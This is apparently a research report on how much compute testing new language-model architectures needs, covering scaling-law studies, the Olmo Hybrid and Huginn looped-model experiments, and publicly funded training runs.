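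He started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models of their time and came with detailed technical reports. He listed the techniques their developers had used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each technique, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models trained for the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

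By this method, the original transformer took about 4e19 FLOP. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and a single H100 could now repeat the work in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no compute. About half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s.

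These overall figures make architecture research look as if it needs less compute than it does. Nine of the techniques needed almost no compute, but none of them is an architecture. Eight do the same calculation faster or spread it over more chips, so their inventors could check the result without training a whole model. The ninth is a tool for splitting text into tokens. A new architecture changes the result of the calculation, so someone has to train a model with it to find out how well it works.

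Barnett lists eight architectural changes, and the compute used to demonstrate them rose steeply over time. The four from 2017 to 2021 took between 4e19 and 5.6e20 FLOP, or at most about 400 H100-hours. The four from 2023 and 2024 took between 1.9e21 and 1.56e23 FLOP. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, took the most compute. It used about 111,000 H100-hours' worth, nearly 4,000 times as much as the transformer.

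Barnett found that compute requirements grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding techniques that needed almost no compute. Chip performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on a typical successful idea nearly doubled annually. If the trends continued to 2028, the median technique would take 1e24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That much compute is about 700,000 H100-hours, or half the ceiling of the UK's 2026 open call.

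The extrapolation is based on 27 techniques, and it may reflect how much compute companies could afford more than how much the ideas require. Teams with faster hardware also used more FLOP. Barnett expects researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

Existing public awards look adequate by this measure. Of the 36 techniques, 25 took no more FLOP than the UK's standing Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours can supply. The technique that used the most compute, from a 2024 study of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85e23 FLOP, well within the open call's ceiling. Academic teams produced seven of the 36, including one that used 1.25e23 FLOP. The number of chips that can run together also matters. One method for splitting training across chips briefly needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s running together, and many university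 clusters can't run one job across several machines.

The estimates also leave out much of the compute that research takes. They cover only successful techniques that two companies chose to use, so they miss failed designs and the failed attempts behind the successes. They exclude anything companies developed for closed models and everything after pretraining. They also count only the compute used for the first paper on each technique. The transformer's 4e19 FLOP went into demonstrating it in machine translation, and later researchers had to find out whether it would make a good general language model. Barnett points out that validating an idea at scale may take much more compute than introducing it, often spread over several papers.

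### Measuring how a design scales

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent example of such validation, compares a transformer with a hybrid architecture under nearly identical conditions. Most of the researchers work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. In three-quarters of the hybrid's layers, they replaced attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. Such layers use little memory on long texts and are good at tracking things that change, but they lose details that no longer fit in the summary. The remaining attention layers can still access the exact words.

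To compare how the two designs scale, the researchers fitted this curve to each:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B set how much loss limited parameters and limited data add, and the exponents α and β set how quickly that added loss shrinks as each grows.

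Fitting the curve means finding the five constants that best match a set of measured losses. Merrill and colleagues at Ai2 trained each architecture at seven sizes between 60 million and a billion parameters. They measured the loss at five points in each run, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 measurements per architecture. Testing five training lengths would normally require five separate runs for each model size, because developers reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards zero before they judge a model. The team avoided most of that computation by reducing the rate at five points along one long run and measuring the loss each time.

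At the nominal model sizes, such a series takes about 2e21 FLOP per architecture, or 1,500 H100-hours. A Gateway award could cover about six architectures. The team tested 14 variants this way, including different recurrent layers and proportions of attention. Testing all 14 would take roughly 20,000 H100-hours.

They then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens to compare it with Olmo 3, a transformer Ai2 had already trained at that size. The fitted curves predicted the final loss of both models to within 0.28%. The hybrid reached the same loss as the transformer on a collection of web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer.

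The large run took 2.6e23 FLOP, about 130 times as much as one architecture's entire series of small runs. That is 186,000 H100-hours, more than the UK's Innovator route ever offered. A team without an already trained transformer to compare against would have to train both models, which would take about 370,000 H100-hours.

The small runs predicted the loss of larger models well, but they could hardly settle which design would be better at those sizes. The prediction for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was off by 1.69%, or about 0.03 in loss, which is about as large as the hybrid's measured lead at 7 billion parameters. At 1e22 FLOP, the curves put the hybrid's loss 0.042 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

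Merrill and colleagues found a statistically clear advantage in the constant B only when they gave all the architectures the same exponents. This was reasonable, since the exponents they had fitted separately were statistically indistinguishable. But it assumes that all the designs improve at the same rate as they grow, and someone deciding on a frontier run would most want to know whether they do.

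### Why small tests mislead

The Ai2 researchers also built a hybrid with Mamba2 in place of Gated DeltaNet. It beat the transformer on a set of maths, coding and question-answering tests at all six sizes from 60 million to 760 million parameters, but lost at 1 billion. A team that stopped at 760 million would have reported a consistent win. The reversal rests on a single pair of models with somewhat different parameter counts, so it may be partly accidental, but few academic tests of architectures provide firmer evidence.

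For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models at Google, covering ten architectures and sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture changed with scale. The plain transformer was not always ahead at a given size, but it improved most reliably as it grew. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed, did well at the smallest sizes and then fell behind. Some designs also predicted text well in pretraining but did badly when adapted to particular tasks.

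Tay and colleagues trained every design for the same number of steps with the same optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so a few may have done worse because this training didn't suit them. Their conclusions can also become outdated. The Performer, an early attempt to reduce the compute attention needs on long texts, improved by only 2.7% between two sizes at which the transformer improved by 8.4%. But several companies now train large models in which most layers use recurrence or newer forms of attention that need less compute.

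A small test can also understate a design's advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network widely used for language before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gave about 77 times. Most later improvements to the transformer gave less than a twofold gain each, and together they barely changed how it scaled.

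So a small test may be good enough for a modest refinement but least reliable for the rare change that matters most. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some designs do worse than the standard architecture at small scale and better at large scale. Suppose a new design needs 1.5 times as much compute as a transformer at 1e20 FLOP, so researchers who tested it only at that scale would reject it. If its relative efficiency improves 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, it would break even at 1e21 FLOP and need less than a third of the transformer's compute at 1e24.

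How often this happens is uncertain. The models in that comparison had at most 29 million parameters, so the larger multiples are extrapolations, and the team says they are sensitive to the slope fitted for the LSTM. The Ai2 researchers, working with much larger models, found no clear difference in slope between their hybrid and the transformer. A short series of small models is enough to detect a constant saving, but detecting a change in slope takes a longer series.

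Unequal tuning also distorts the results. Every design has settings, such as the learning rate and the number of examples in each batch, that researchers must adjust to get the best performance. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on how to scale LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search for settings at every model size might narrow the gap they measured, and they expect a new architecture could need a similar effort.

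The bias can also favour the new method, because researchers have more reason to tune their own invention than the baseline it has to beat. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found this with optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Correcting the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned baseline, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

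A sceptical company would ask whether the baseline was tuned as carefully as the new architecture, so a fair comparison has to include the compute for tuning both. When Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimisers, they repeated their search over settings for each one in six combinations of model size and data. They also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse late in a run as the learning rate fell, so stopping both runs early to save money can identify the wrong one as better. Architectures may behave differently from optimisers.

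### The ladder of test sizes

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 7e9 × 1e12, or 4.2e22 FLOP. At 1.4e18 FLOP per H100-hour, that is 30,000 H100-hours.

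The table applies the same conversion to tests of increasing size. The last column gives the smallest UK award for researchers with a ceiling that would have covered the run, under the 2025 and 2026 terms.

| Training run | FLOP | H100-hours | Award that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2e20 | 86 | Gateway (10,000) |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 7.8e20 | 560 | Gateway |
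| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2e22 | 30,000 | Innovator (150,000) |
| 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 2.6e23 | 186,000 | AI for Science (1 million) |
| 70 billion parameters, 4.8 trillion tokens | 2e24 | 1.4 million | AI open access (1.4 million) |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 7e25 | 48 million | none |

The smallest run does not need a public programme. Four of the older A100s would finish it in about three days, and a typical academic could already use that many for days at a time in 2024. Many published comparisons are near this scale. *FG²-GDN* (2026) introduces a refinement of Gated DeltaNet and tests it at 340 million parameters and at 1.3 billion, the size in the second row of the table. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares six hybrids with a transformer, mostly at between 15 million and 104 million parameters,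 and tests only one of the six at 477 million.

Public compute makes the most difference for the runs in the middle rows. A run of 30,000 H100-hours would take about ten months on four H100s, but 64 could finish it in under three weeks. The run needs three times as many hours as a Gateway award provides. In November 2026 the routes to larger awards were closed, so a team with good results at a billion parameters would have had to wait to start it.

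The largest award would be enough to train one model with 70 billion parameters, but not also the transformer needed for comparison. It might be better to train matched pairs of smaller models, since researchers can learn little about an architecture from one large model with nothing to compare it to.

These conversions favour established designs because they assume that chips run at 40% of their peak speed, which engineers have learned to achieve with transformers. Sun reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that with many existing designs that use linear attention, a form whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text, chips spend much of the training time waiting for data from memory. If a new architecture ran at 20% of peak, the 7-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens would take 60,000 hours, and the largest award would supply only 1e24 FLOP. Writing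 faster code might then save more machine time than any larger award could add.

### Persuading someone to stake a frontier run

A company can repeat an academic test and then run bigger ones of its own before attempting a frontier run. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied 1.4 million H100-hours in about 50 minutes. Outsiders need to persuade the company to give their architecture a place in its queue of experiments and some of its engineers' time. Good pretraining results might once have been enough for that, but companies now do much more training after pretraining, and pretraining tests can miss problems that appear at that later stage.

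Sun, who led pretraining at the Chinese company MiniMax, describes such a case with MiniMax-Text-01, a hybrid of full attention and a linear kind called Lightning Attention. The company's small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale the hybrid had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. The team devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model. MiniMax later went back to full attention for its M2 model.

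Other problems appeared only during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing well on tasks. Sun recalls serious trouble with numerical precision at that stage, and says that on harder tasks it takes far more compute to tell a real difference between two designs from chance. By November 2025, LMSYS (2025), which develops software for running language models, was citing MiniMax's experience as a warning against trusting benchmark scores from small models.

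MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which a token draws only on those within a fixed distance before it. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the score on one test with texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 90.0 to 72.0. But Sun explains that MiniMax converted a partly trained model, which had already formed long-range patterns of attention that further training could hardly change. The result is therefore evidence against switching to the design partway through training, but much weaker evidence against using it from the start.

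MiniMax's account defends the company's own decision and gives few measurements. Other developers weighed the same trade-off differently. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as models that keep full attention in only a minority of their layers. It describes Mamba, RWKV and Hyena, which use no attention, as relatively small, with under 15 billion parameters. MiniMax itself planned for its later M3 model to use a new form of sparse attention, in which each token draws on a selection of the others. MiniMax's experience is therefore weak evidence about which architecture is best, though it is a good guide to what a company will want to know about a new one.

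The Ai2 experiment shows the same problem under more controlled conditions. After pretraining, Merrill and colleagues gave the hybrid part of the training that Ai2 had designed for Olmo 3. They trained it first on long worked examples of reasoning, then on following instructions, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge, finishing 4.5 points ahead on MMLU, but it was 10 to 13 points behind on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

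This doesn't show that hybrids reason badly. The hybrid was only 2 to 3 points behind on AIME after the first of the three stages, and level or slightly ahead after the second. The training examples had been chosen with transformers in mind, and Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting them would help. The hybrid's scores also depended on settings in the software that generates text. Scores dropped sharply without two of these settings, one of which initially made the hybrid slower than the transformer at most text lengths. Later changes to the software recovered much of the lost speed. The transformer's tuning advantage therefore extends well past pretraining, and an outside team would have to overcome it at each stage.

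A test that ends with pretraining can still rule out a bad design or justify a larger experiment. It is no longer enough to show that a company should switch architectures, because the company's products may depend on long reasoning or on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may need to keep track of a very long record of its own actions. A hybrid's smaller memory needs could be a great advantage there, but any tendency to lose details could be a serious fault. The loss on short passages does not reliably measure either effect.

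Adding the stages after pretraining need not multiply the compute required at academic scale. Wen and colleagues put pretraining at over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, though developers have since spent more on reinforcement learning. The Ai2 team had not yet completed reinforcement learning with its hybrid. Based on speeds measured on A100s, it projected that generating about 1.7 million practice answers of up to 32,000 tokens each would take about 74,000 GPU-hours with the transformer and 59,000 with the hybrid on the slower setting.

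Together with pretraining for both models, this comes to about 500,000 hours, or a little over a third of the open call's ceiling, even if each A100-hour is counted as a full H100-hour. The estimate leaves out tuning, failed runs and the parameter updates in reinforcement learning, but the largest public awards could still cover a matched pair of 7-billion-parameter models with a long reasoning stage.

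Researchers who want to show that a design is easier to align have to train models beyond pretraining. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour after that stage, so comparing two models that have only learned to predict text reveals little about how well each would follow its developers' intentions. Merrill and colleagues did not examine how switching to a hybrid would affect safety, which they name as a subject for future work.

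## What have researchers built with large public allocations?

In late 2023, the US Department of Energy awarded a University of Maryland group a large block of supercomputer time to train new neural network architectures. This is the closest existing test of whether public computing power can change which kind of AI is built. The group used part of the time to train Huginn, a language model that works on a problem internally by running the same layers many times. Better-known models trained with public support, such as France's BLOOM and Switzerland's Apertus, use the standard transformer architecture.

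### The Maryland award

The time came through the department's INCITE competition. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* (2023) gives the amounts for 2024 as 600,000 node-hours on Frontier in Tennessee, plus 100,000 on Polaris and 50,000 on Aurora, both in Illinois. INCITE accepted 75 of 108 proposals that year. Panels of scientists judged the research, and the computing centres checked whether each project's code was ready to run on very large numbers of processors.

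Abhinav Bhatele, who works on parallel computing, led the project with Tom Goldstein, a machine-learning researcher. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's project summary, *Democratizing AI by Training Deployable Open-source Language Models*, lists three directions: better software for training across many GPUs, fine-tuning models for supercomputing tasks, and a search for efficient alternatives to the transformer. Alignment was not among the stated aims. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Wins DOE Award to Advance AI Using Supercomputers*, Goldstein wanted these alternatives to suit small academic laboratories by needing less memory and being able to use more or less compute after training.

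Each Frontier node has four AMD cards, which software treats as eight GPUs. At the speed the team later reached with Huginn, 600,000 node-hours would supply about 1e24 FLOP. That equals about 700,000 H100-hours, or half the ceiling of the UK's 2026 open call.

### How Huginn works

A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers once. If a problem needs more computation, the usual remedy is to have the model write out intermediate steps, so that each new token gives it another pass through the stack. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a model that can do the extra work before it produces a token. It has three groups of ordinary transformer layers, which it uses in this order:

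1. Two layers, called the prelude, turn the input text x into an internal representation: e = P(x).
2. The model creates a starting state, s₀, out of random numbers.
3. Four layers, called the core, combine the current state with e and produce a new state: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁). The model repeats this step r times.
4. Two final layers, called the coda, turn the last state into a probability for each possible next token: p = C(sᵣ).

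The core receives e on every pass to keep the calculation tied to the question. If it received the text only at the start, the result would depend on the starting state alone, and repeated passes could not settle reliably on an answer. The random start is meant to make the model reach the same result wherever it begins.

Huginn has eight layers, with two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. Only the core layers repeat, and users can choose the number of repetitions each time they run the model. With 32 repetitions, the text goes through the equivalent of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Of the model's 3.5 billion parameters, about 1.5 billion are in the core, 1.5 billion are in the prelude and coda together, and 0.5 billion are in the table that represents tokens.

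The team trained the model to work at different depths by choosing the number of repetitions at random, with an average of 32 and occasional much higher values. Training normally requires storing the results of every layer and working backwards through them. The team did this for only the last eight repetitions, which kept memory use constant however long the loop ran.

Geiping and colleagues hoped the design would favour general methods of solving problems over memorised facts, because it has few parameters and does a lot of computation with each. They also acknowledged a concern that reasoning inside the network is harder to oversee than reasoning written out in words.

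### The training run

The team first trained small models on up to 10 billion tokens. It could then train either several models too small to be informative or one medium-sized model, and it chose the medium-sized one.

The first attempt soon stopped improving. Each pass through the core made the internal states of different tokens more alike, until the model had the same state for every token in the text. The team changed how the network scaled and combined its signals, and the second attempt recovered from the same problem within 150 steps. But the model then learned to ignore the state from the previous pass. It predicted text equally well with one repetition or 32, so the extra passes used computing power without improving its predictions. The third attempt succeeded after the team lowered the learning rate and restored an earlier arrangement of normalisation layers, which keep signals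 within a stable range.

Neither fault had appeared in small tests, where models trained successfully with every normalisation scheme the team tried and the parameters' starting values made very little difference. Small tests can give a wrong idea of how good a design is, and here they also failed to show that the full-sized model would not train without changes. A group with only enough machine time for one attempt would have ended up without a working model.

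The hardware caused trouble too. The run used 512 nodes, or 4,096 GPUs, but standard training software repeatedly froze beyond 128 to 256 nodes when the network connections were set to run at an acceptable speed. After trial and error, the team wrote its own communication code, which sent data between nodes in packets of exactly 64 megabytes. Each GPU then averaged 52 to 64 trillion operations a second, compared with 109 trillion on a single node. That was 27% to 33% of the nominal peak of 192 trillion, below the usual assumption of 40%. The looped design was easier to split across the machine than a conventional model needing the same compute, because its few parameters fit on each GPU and left less data to exchange.

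Training ran in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, mostly in early December 2024, and covered 795 billion tokens. If every segment had lasted the full 12 hours, the run would have used about 129,000 node-hours (512 nodes × 12 hours × 21 segments). At 1 to 1.2 million tokens a second, 795 billion tokens take roughly 200 hours, and 4,096 GPUs running at the reported speeds for that long do about 1.7e23 FLOP. The team reports that Huginn used nearly as much compute per token as a transformer with 32 billion parameters, which implies a similar total of 1.5e23 FLOP.

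The larger figure is about 120,000 H100-hours, worth around $240,000 at $2 an hour. It excludes the failed starts and the small experiments, many of which ran on a cluster in Tübingen, Germany. It also excludes salaries, though the project needed people who could rewrite a supercomputer's communication software.

The successful run took at most 22% of the Frontier award, so the award could have covered at least four such runs. But Geiping and colleagues say they had only enough compute for one large run. The award also had to support two other research directions, and the run came in the last month of the award year. Long queues for 512 nodes at once may have limited the team more than the total number of hours did, since the team added segments whenever the machine had room.

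### What the results show

The team also trained a second model with the same layers and data as Huginn, but only one pass through the core. It stopped training this model at 180 billion tokens and compared it with Huginn at the same point. It then compared the final Huginn with other open models, including several versions of Ai2's OLMo.

In the table, GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. Its first score counts only correct answers in a required format, and its second also counts those in other formats. MMLU tests general knowledge, and ARC Challenge consists of hard school science questions. Guessing would score about 25% on either of these two tests. The FLOP figures are calculated from the sizes of the models and their training data, except for Huginn's, which is calculated from the speed of its training run.

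| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recurrent twin | 3.5 billion | 180 billion | 4e21 | 1.8 / 2.2 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Huginn, early | 3.5 billion | 180 billion | 4e22 | 9.0 / 10.2 | 25.6 | 29.2 |
| Huginn, final | 3.5 billion | 795 billion | 1.7e23 | 34.8 / 42.1 | 31.4 | 38.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1e23 | 6.1 / 7.3 | 28.4 | 40.3 |
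| OLMo-7B, July 2024 | 7 billion | 2.75 trillion | 1.2e23 | 28.9 / 28.9 | 50.2 | 43.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7e23 | 61.9 / 66.2 | 60.6 | 57.4 |

Huginn solved about five times as many maths problems as its twin after training on the same amount of text. Its ability clearly came from the repeated passes, because the final model solved none of the problems when limited to one pass. Its single-pass scores also hardly changed between 180 billion tokens and the end of training, so nearly everything it learned in that period depended on repeated passes.

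But the twin matched Huginn only in training data. Huginn used about ten times as much compute per token, and a larger transformer given that compute would also have beaten the twin. The experiment did not compare Huginn with a conventional model of about 32 billion parameters trained on the same 180 billion tokens. Training one would have taken about 3.5e22 FLOP, or 25,000 H100-hours, a fifth of what the main run took. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that looping turns extra compute into better answers, but not whether it does so more efficiently than adding layers.

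The OLMo models offer a limited comparison. OLMo 2 used almost exactly as much training compute as Huginn and did much better on all three tests. Huginn used about one and a half times as much compute as the July 2024 OLMo and beat it at maths, but fell well behind on general knowledge. Some of that gap is expected, because Huginn has half as many parameters in which to store facts. On a set of science questions, Huginn scored 38.2 and OLMo 2 scored 46.2. When each question came with a relevant fact, the gap narrowed, with scores of 49.2 and 53.4.

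These comparisons mix the effects of architecture and data. Ai2 had refined its training text over several generations of models. The Maryland team had no time to test its own mixture, which it had weighted heavily towards code and mathematics, hoping to bring out reasoning. That choice probably raised Huginn's maths scores relative to the older OLMo models and lowered its scores for general knowledge. The team also didn't reduce the learning rate at the end of training. Averaging the last 75 saved versions of the model to imitate this, and using 64 repetitions, raised the second GSM8K score to 47.2.

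Researchers also can't tell from a single run how the design's advantage changes with size. Ai2's later series of small models took about 2e21 FLOP per architecture. A similar series for a looped design that needs ten times as much compute per token would have taken about 2e22, an eighth of what Huginn took. The case for one large model was that looping might have benefits that appear only at scale, and the two failures did appear only there. The Maryland group learned how to train such a model, which a series of tiny ones would not have taught it, but it produced weaker evidence about whether the design is worth using.

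### Adding loops to existing models

The team released Huginn's training data, code and many intermediate versions. Several later projects applied its methods to models that others had already trained, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, started with three open transformers of about a billion parameters each. From one of these, the 22-layer TinyLlama, they kept the first four layers as the prelude, eight later ones as the core and the last four as the coda, and discarded the other six. Removing layers damages a model, so they trained the shortened model on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text to recover, then on another 26 billion with more mathematics and instructions. For comparison, they trained the original TinyLlama on the same 52 billion tokens.

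The looped version scored 51.2 on GSM8K with 32 repetitions, while the ordinary one scored 45.2, even though the looped version had only about 700 million parameters outside its token tables. The two scored about the same on general knowledge. Both beat Huginn's published maths score, though the test conditions were somewhat different. The ordinary version is a standard transformer with a billion parameters, so its higher score suggests that Huginn's data or short training had held it back considerably.

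Training the looped version took roughly 5e20 FLOP, or 400 H100-hours, about a three-hundredth of Huginn's total. The UK's standing Gateway award would cover 25 such runs. This figure excludes the compute that TinyLlama's developers had already used to train their model on 3 trillion tokens. That earlier training was valuable. In a separate test on 120 billion tokens, McLeish and colleagues compared a looped model built from a Llama transformer with one that started from random values. By extending the two models' training curves, they estimated that the model started from random values would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

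They also answered part of the objection to Huginn's twin. When they plotted maths scores against training compute, the looped models did about as well as ordinary ones at small budgets and kept improving after the ordinary ones had levelled off. Most of these experiments used about 50 billion tokens, and McLeish and colleagues say their method still needs testing on much larger models. For this cheaper version of the recipe, the paper credits the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an NSF-funded institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It does not mention INCITE, the large award that helped produce the original.

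*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) also converts an existing model and borrows Huginn's practice of randomly varying the number of repetitions. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) added a loop to an existing model with half a billion parameters. In one version, he trained only 6 million new parameters. He tested the approach on synthetic puzzles in which a model must follow a chain of rules, such as "Ben passes to Max", for a given number of steps. With 180 million parameters trained, the looped model solved 84% of the puzzles, while a model of the same size trained to write out its steps solved 72%. On chains longer than ten steps, the looped model solved 53% and the other model solved 2.5%.

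A puzzle with exactly one rule to apply per loop suits a looped model unusually well. When Shapiro trained the model to run the rule in reverse, no version learned the new task while keeping both the old one and its general abilities. Because the method handles only one procedure at a time, it is still far from replacing written reasoning.

Some better-controlled experiments could run on small machines. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) compares four looped models and cautions that the one trained at random depths also differed from the rest in size, vocabulary, data and training recipe. It proposes training a single architecture twice on identical data, changing only how depth is treated, and estimates that a small version would take several GPU-days. Most academic groups could do that with their own equipment.

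### Small tests on European machines

A second group has studied looped designs on public supercomputers, at a much smaller scale. For *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Licakova, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), of the University of Linz and the Austrian company NXAI, used two EuroHPC machines, Leonardo and Portugal's Deucalion. They wanted to fix a practical weakness of looping. A looped transformer generating text normally stores a separate memory of all earlier tokens for each repetition, so its memory use rises with every extra pass.

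They tried three remedies. The first replaced most of the attention layers with recurrent ones. This worked only when enough attention layers remained, and much better with Gated DeltaNet, the layer Ai2 used in its hybrid, than with an alternative called mLSTM. The second confined the loop to a separate workspace, as in the earlier PARCAE design. These models scored between 10.5 and 12.5 on a combined set of benchmarks in the main comparison, against 15.0 for an ordinary transformer trained on the same 5 billion tokens. One of them caught up after training on nearly six times as much data. The third remedy trained the model to reuse memory from earlier repetitions, and kept scores close to those of the full looped transformer.

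The ordinary transformer had 406 million parameters, so training it took about 1.2e19 FLOP, or 9 H100-hours. A version with six repetitions would need perhaps 50 H100-hours. The supercomputers let the group test many variants, including ones that failed, but each variant could have been trained on a university's own chips. Given what happened in Maryland, it is uncertain whether the successful variants would still work at Huginn's scale.

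One search of the recent literature can't establish how common such work is. Researchers often credit their computing centre only in an acknowledgement, so the title and summary of a paper about a new architecture may not mention that the work used a public machine.

### BLOOM, Apertus and OMAI

Larger public efforts have mostly tried to produce a useful open model. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM in 2022. BLOOM is a transformer with 176 billion parameters, trained on 366 billion tokens. The run used 384 A100s of the French public supercomputer Jean Zay for about three and a half months. It took about 1.1 million GPU-hours and 3.9e23 FLOP, more than twice Huginn's total.

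BigScience wanted researchers to have an openly documented model that covered many languages, at a time when companies kept most models of that size to themselves. It tested several transformer variants before the main run, but chose to stay with model families that had already scaled well and had good public software. According to the collaboration's paper on BLOOM, it excluded mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because it found no widely used GPU software suitable for training them at that scale. It excluded state space models because they had performed worse on language tasks at the time. The paper calls both approaches promising.

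Apertus, released in September 2025, is a Swiss project by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, the centre's main machine. That implies about 6.3e24 FLOP, or 4.5 million H100-hours. The developers wanted a model that had public training data and methods, supported more than a thousand languages, and respected website owners' opt-outs from AI training. They changed the optimiser and one of the mathematical functions inside each layer, but kept a standard transformer structure. The same compute would have been enough to train 18 models the size of Huginn, plus a conventional model with equal compute to compare with each one.

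The Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure project (OMAI) is the American counterpart. In August 2025 NSF committed $75 million to it and Nvidia another $77 million. Ai2 leads the project, which aims to give scientists fully open models that handle images and data as well as text. A tenth of the money would buy 7.6 million H100-hours at $2 an hour, over 60 times what Huginn used. Ai2's main Olmo models are transformers, but its hybrid experiment shows that it can also test alternatives properly, and OMAI's purpose doesn't require a particular architecture.

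Some of INCITE's recent AI awards have similar aims. According to INCITE's summaries for 2026, AuroraGPT received 3 million node-hours on Aurora to develop scientific models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. Another project received 700,000 node-hours on Frontier, more than Maryland had, for language models trained on the health records of American veterans. Its existing models can process 4,096 tokens at a time, while the average patient's history exceeds 126,000. A recurrent or hybrid design might suit texts that long. The project plans to build an energy-efficient model with 100 billion parameters, but the summary does not specify its architecture.

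### Why the transformer is the usual choice

These projects used established architectures mainly because of their purpose. A team that has promised a Swiss language model or a tool for doctors has little to gain from an architecture that may fail, and its users want something that works with existing software. If the model performs badly, the funder will see a failed project. A project designed to compare architectures can succeed even if the new design performs worse, because others can use the evidence.

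Large allocations also tend to cover only one main run. Two attempts to train Huginn failed before one worked, and fixing the problems required researchers who understood both the model's mathematics and the machine. BigScience had a fixed number of GPU-hours for a model 50 times larger, so a similar failure could have used up much of its allocation. It was sensible for BigScience to stick with a design whose problems others had already solved.

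Selection rules may add to this caution. INCITE checks whether code can run efficiently at scale, which favours mature software, and transformers have plenty of it. The Maryland team passed these checks, but Bhatele's group already had its own framework for training large models across GPUs. A group with a promising architecture but no such framework would have found it harder to apply.

Conventional public models have still reduced the computing needed for architecture research. Ai2 could compare its hybrid with Olmo 3, and McLeish and colleagues converted an OLMo model as well as TinyLlama. For a group with 10,000 GPU-hours, a well-documented transformer to modify or use as a baseline may be more useful than a larger allocation.

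## Do companies take up architectures that began outside them?

Companies have adopted several architectural ideas from universities, sometimes within months of a promising small test. Most of these ideas seemed likely to make models cheaper to run, and the companies themselves paid for the expensive tests. Researchers used public compute for some of the early work, but seldom to follow a small test of a design with a large one.

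*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that every major architectural transition in AI began where scientists were free to explore alternatives to the dominant approach of their day. It credits companies as well as universities with giving researchers this freedom, and names Bell Labs, IBM Research and DeepMind. The paper came out of a workshop that NSF convened in August 2025, and it argues for public investment in neuroscience-inspired AI.

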